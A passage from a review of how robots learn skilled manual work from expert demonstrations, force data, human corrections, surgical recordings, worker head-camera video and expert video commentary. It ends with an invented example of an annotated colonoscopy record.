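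Force measurements may recover part of such cues. Skinner, Diller and colleagues (2018), in *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, extended CTA to cover perception and movement as well as decisions, because they thought existing forms might not give enough detail to build a tutoring program for robotic surgery. In an experiment they cite, people pulled on tissue and judged its consistency, and their judgments followed the logarithm of measurements such as peak force. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 newton to 2 feels like the same change as going from 2 to 4. A researcher can use this relationship to estimate what a surgeon felt from a force recording.

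Robots can sometimes do without force sensing. Amin and colleagues' robot received no force sensor input, yet it ground coffee, pressed it down in the filter, locked the filter into an espresso machine and served a double shot in more than 90% of attempts. It may have had indirect evidence of resistance, because an arm that pushes against something stops short of its target position. But success meant completing the steps in time without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. It didn't depend on how the coffee tasted, which a barista would consider when deciding how hard to press.

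Force data can help on tasks where contact is the main difficulty. In 2025, Yu and colleagues tested a policy called ForceVLA on five such tasks. They reported that it improved average success by 23.2% over policies built on an earlier robot model, π0, and succeeded up to 80% of the time on tasks such as inserting a plug. ForceVLA also has components for combining force with vision, so the gain can't be attributed to the sensor alone.

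A fair test of whether touch data helps would be to train the same policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with the force signal and once without, and compare the quality of the finished work. If the force signal made no difference, touch could still matter to the expert, because the sensor may measure the wrong thing. For example, a sensor in the handle of a file records the total force but not the vibration a silversmith relies on to notice that the file is starting to skid.

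### Correcting the robot

One way to collect demonstrations of recovery from errors is to let the robot try the task and have a person take over when it goes wrong. The best-known version is DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011. *SurgeCount* (2026) used a form of it for a robot that counts surgical sponges. The researchers ran the current policy, and wherever it began to fail, an operator steered the robot back to a position where it could continue. They threw away the failing actions, added the operator's corrections to the original demonstrations, and trained the policy again.

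The person therefore spends time on the situations this particular robot gets into, which neither an expert nor a researcher could have listed in advance. Experts similarly improve a rubric after seeing bad AI output.

Corrections could help simply because they add data. *CARE* (2026) controlled for this in simulation by giving every version 150 ordinary demonstrations plus 50 more recordings for each type of error. The extra recordings were corrections for CARE and ordinary examples of the same stages of the task for the others. One of the other versions detected errors with the same monitor as CARE, then returned to the end of the previous stage and tried again. It improved only a little, but CARE improved substantially more. Going back undoes an error, but the robot still has no example of what to do in the position where it failed. CARE also carried out its corrections differently, so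 the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the recordings.

The timing of a correction also affects what the robot learns. If the operator waits until the gripper has missed, the recording shows a recovery, and the robot may learn to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator could see the robot's planned movement and step in before it happened. The researchers paired each rejected plan with the operator's movement from the same starting position and trained the policy to prefer the operator's version. Robots trained this way made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than those trained on late corrections.

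These pairs include an action that a person judged to be wrong, which ordinary demonstrations lack. Like other paired comparisons, they don't include the reason for that judgment.

People also correct a robot only when they see it fail. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tested a system that builds robot programs from people's spoken or written corrections. Sometimes an unreliable grasp happened to work, so nobody corrected it, and the system had no stored skill to use when the same grasp failed later. Two participants who gave only one correction on the first task could not complete the second task without giving more corrections.

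### Corrections combined with practice

Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence doubt that corrections are enough. Taking over from a moving robot disrupts the task, and even an expert operator's corrections vary in quality. Corrections also do little to improve subtle aspects of performance, such as speed. Their method, RECAP, therefore combines corrections with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts.

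People first label each attempt a success or a failure. A second program learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. The training then gives each action an advantage, which measures whether the action brought the end closer than expected:

advantage = (steps predicted before) − (steps taken) − (steps predicted after)

If the program predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later predicts 900, the advantage is 1,000 − 50 − 900, or +50. If it predicts 980 instead, the advantage is −30. The policy trains on all the actions, each labeled as having a high or low advantage. When the robot works, it gets the "high" label as an instruction.

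RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For assembling cardboard boxes, the researchers collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each of two rounds, and the number of boxes per hour doubled. Because the training used both kinds of data, this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. Without any corrections, a robot trained to fold T-shirts and shorts completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds. In a stricter test, where the collar had to face up, practice alone raised the success rate to 97%.

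RECAP labels every human correction as good. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a similar system whose designers value corrections because they cover failures and recoveries, but don't automatically treat the operator's actions as ones to copy. That seems wiser for craft work, because an operator may rescue a falling pot in a way that no potter would want repeated.

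The kind of expert who makes the recording also matters. In robotics, "expert" often means someone who is good at steering a robot, which is a different skill from a tailor's. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's paper on its next model, describes a laundry test with operators who averaged 375 hours of remote-control practice.

The newer model can learn from demonstrations of uneven quality because its training data are labeled with how well and how fast a person or robot did the task. The company also taught it to use an air fryer by talking it through the steps. When asked to load a sweet potato without this help, the robot made several false starts and did not finish. It did much better with the help. The researchers then trained the part of the system that chooses the next step on several of these coached sessions, and the robot got better at doing the task on its own, without any new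 remote-control recordings.

Words were enough here because the robot could already grasp, pull and push, so the person only had to supply the order of the steps. The combat engineers in the mine-detection study likewise already knew how to handle a detector. It is much less clear that words would help with a movement the robot couldn't already make.

### A surgical robot that responds to words

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of verbal corrections in skilled manual work. It trained a robot on the part of gallbladder surgery in which a surgeon closes two small tubes with clips and cuts them. The robot then completed this part without human help on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the animal and which it had not seen before.

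The system has two policies. The upper policy uses the images to produce a task instruction, such as to place the first clip, and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and selects which of the two applies. The lower policy receives only the selected one and moves the instruments. A video on the project's web page, *SRT-H*, shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once and the upper policy redirecting it to one. A person can also give the corrections aloud.

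The robot completed 136 tasks across the eight operations, 17 in each, and corrected its own mistakes. Eight operations is a small sample, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 63% to 100%. The tissue was dead, and *SutureBot* (2025) notes that these tasks need considerably less dexterity than suturing.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings used to train a robot to perform gallbladder surgery. Two research assistants without clinical jobs made the recordings after a surgical resident had trained them, and one of the two made 94% of them. The robot learned from videos of surgeons, according to Cosmos' news report *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, which differs from the paper's account. The recordings last some 20 hours and consist of about 13,200 ordinary demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries, in which the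 assistants deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to recover.

The assistants needed many recordings from each gallbladder, so they usually closed the scissors only partway and used clips that wouldn't lock. They made the real cut only in the last repetition. For the other cutting demonstrations, the researchers calculated the missing blade motion and added it to the data. The data include video and the position of every joint, but not force. They leave out about 10% of the gallbladders, whose tubes crossed or branched abnormally.

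A surgeon's knowledge therefore entered the data mainly through the plan of which tubes to clip, how many clips to use and where to put them. This was enough for a robot to do the task, which shows that the data does not always have to come from an expert's hands. But the researchers removed the abnormal gallbladders, which would have called for more of a surgeon's judgment.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes recording a surgeon directly, using a device fitted to the instruments, during an operation on a live rabbit. A robot trained on such recordings then removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. Each time, it worked for 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments, from approaching the tissue to making the final cut with an electrically heated tool. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped the arm before it reached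 the tissue. Four animals are too few to estimate the robot's reliability, but the experiment shows that a robot can be trained on a surgeon's own movements without anyone steering a robot first.

Kim and colleagues also tested versions of their system without the verbal corrections, without the cameras on the instruments and without the two-level design. They found that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from errors. This is good evidence for verbal instructions, but the instructions were about movement and never included a reason, such as "that clip would close both tubes".

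Reasons are harder to use because people word them in many ways. In a test described in *RoboThink* (2026), a robot policy succeeded in only 51% of attempts when given reworded requests, such as "The stove needs to be on now" instead of "turn on the stove". Feedback about the robot's movements could correct a drifting arm but not a misinterpreted request.

### Cameras on workers

Recording workers at their jobs is a much cheaper way to collect demonstrations than steering a robot, and companies now do it on a large scale. Build AI's Egocentric-10K, from late 2025, contains about 10,000 hours of video from more than 2,000 factory workers. The apron packer in Karur and the people stitching shoe soles in RoboCap-10k are other examples of this kind of recording.

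A head camera records real work at its normal speed, including small slips and repairs a staged demonstration would leave out. It also shows roughly what the worker was facing. But the video doesn't contain robot commands. A program first has to estimate where the worker's hands were, often while a tool or the material hides the fingers. A robot with two-fingered grippers also can't copy everything five fingers do. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that the ability to learn from human video emerges as robot models grow. The training data for π0.7 include such video.

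Video of a shoemaker at work doesn't show how tightly the thread is pulled or, by itself, whether the sole held. Many factories already inspect their products, so a company could attach the inspector's verdict to the video of each shoe. That would help separate good stitching from bad without asking the shoemaker to explain the work. To find out why the good stitches were good, somebody would still have to measure the thread tension or talk to the shoemaker.

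### Expert commentary on film

The commentary in *Ego-Exo4D* (2023) is the closest thing to a very large cognitive task analysis on video. Participants wore a camera while they cooked, repaired bicycles, danced, climbed or played music, and other cameras filmed them from outside. 52 experts watched the videos, with two to five assigned to each, and commented on what the person did well or badly and how it affected the result. They could also draw on the video. They made 117,812 comments, each linked to a moment in the video, which took more than 6,000 hours of work, or about three minutes per comment.

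The drawings make this better data than a transcript, because an expert who says a cook's grip is wrong can circle the fingers. Pointing helped the novice chick sexers a great deal. However, the experts were judging somebody else's performance, whereas a CTA interviewer would ask the cook what they had noticed, expected and ruled out. An expert watching a film can also see the pan smoking but can't feel the weight of the knife.

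Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *ExAct*, turned some of the commentary into a test. For each of 3,521 short clips, the test-taker picks the expert's comment from five options. GPT-4o tidied the original comments and wrote the four wrong options, for example by changing "elbow is too low" to "grip is too tight". The researchers removed questions that language models could often answer without the video, and experts checked the rest. The scores were:

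| | All activities | Bike repair | Cooking | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 53% | 46% | 34% |
| People without expertise | 62% | 55% | 67% | 59% |
| Experts | 82% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4o was the best of the models tested, but it is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The models also received only 32 still frames from each clip, which don't capture a violinist's tone or rhythm. This may be one reason for the low score in music.

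People without expertise did much better than guessing, partly because the options mentioned details they would never have thought to look at, such as a basketball player's elbow. Experts still scored 20 points higher, so the comments contain knowledge that most viewers lack.

The checking also limited what ExAct can measure. Experts rejected any question whose answer the video didn't support, which is sensible for a video test but removes comments about anything a viewer can't see. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model knows how tight a bolt should feel, for example.

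### One annotated record

A single record can combine a demonstration, a force measurement, a marked cue, a reason and a correction. Colonoscopy is a good example, because its list of decisions includes how hard the doctor can push without causing harm but doesn't describe how to tell. Imagine a robot pushing the flexible tube through a model of the bowel while a doctor watches, ready to take over. The numbers here are invented and are not safe limits for a patient:

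| Time | Video | Force on the tube | Doctor's mark and reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 s | The next bend gets closer as the tube goes in | 4 newtons | None | Robot pushes |
| 14.0 s | The bend stays still, although another 10 mm of tube has gone in | 7 newtons | Circles the bend: "It stopped coming towards me. The tube is making a loop." | Robot plans to keep pushing |
| 14.5 s | No change | 9 newtons | None | Doctor takes over and stops |
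| 15–18 s | The picture starts to move in step with the tube again | Falls to 3 newtons | "I pull back until the picture follows my hand." | Doctor pulls back 40 mm and twists |
| 19.0 s | The bend gets closer | 4 newtons | None | Doctor pushes again |

The doctor would make the correction first and add the marks and reasons immediately afterwards, while watching the recording. Ericsson and Simon's findings on verbal reports support this order.

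The video, force and movements from 14.5 seconds onwards are a demonstration of a recovery. The robot's plan to keep pushing and the doctor's decision to stop form a pair from which a policy can learn to prefer stopping. The circle could be used to train a second program to spot a stalled picture. Researchers could also use the record as an evaluation by stopping the video at 14.0 seconds and asking an AI system what to do next and why.

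With many such records, researchers could also compare the doctor's stated reason with what the doctor does. Suppose the doctor takes over 200 times and cites a stalled picture in 150 of those cases. Researchers can measure whether the picture had stalled in those 150 cases and count how often it stalled when the doctor let the robot carry on. If the doctor takes over on a stalled picture only when the force is also above 6 newtons, resistance may be part of the judgment even though the doctor never mentioned it. To find out, researchers could vary the picture and the force separately in a simulator. They couldn't compare reasons with actions using interviews alone, or recordings that lack the doctor's reasons.

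The record would still be incomplete. A sensor at the handle measures the total resistance, including friction along the tube, not the pressure on the bowel wall. Nobody sees what would have happened if the robot had kept pushing. The doctor may have noticed something else, such as a change in the wall's color, and not thought to mark it.

Marking and explaining take the expert's time, so a company would want to know whether they improve the robot. None of these studies isolates the value of expert explanations. Kim and colleagues removed verbal commands, the CARE study compared corrections with ordinary demonstrations, and Yi and colleagues tested whether models could recognize an expert's comment. None of them trained one robot on demonstrations and corrections and another on the same recordings with the experts' reasons added. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for paying experts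 to explain their demonstrations rests on trials with human learners, who could already understand a reason and act on it.
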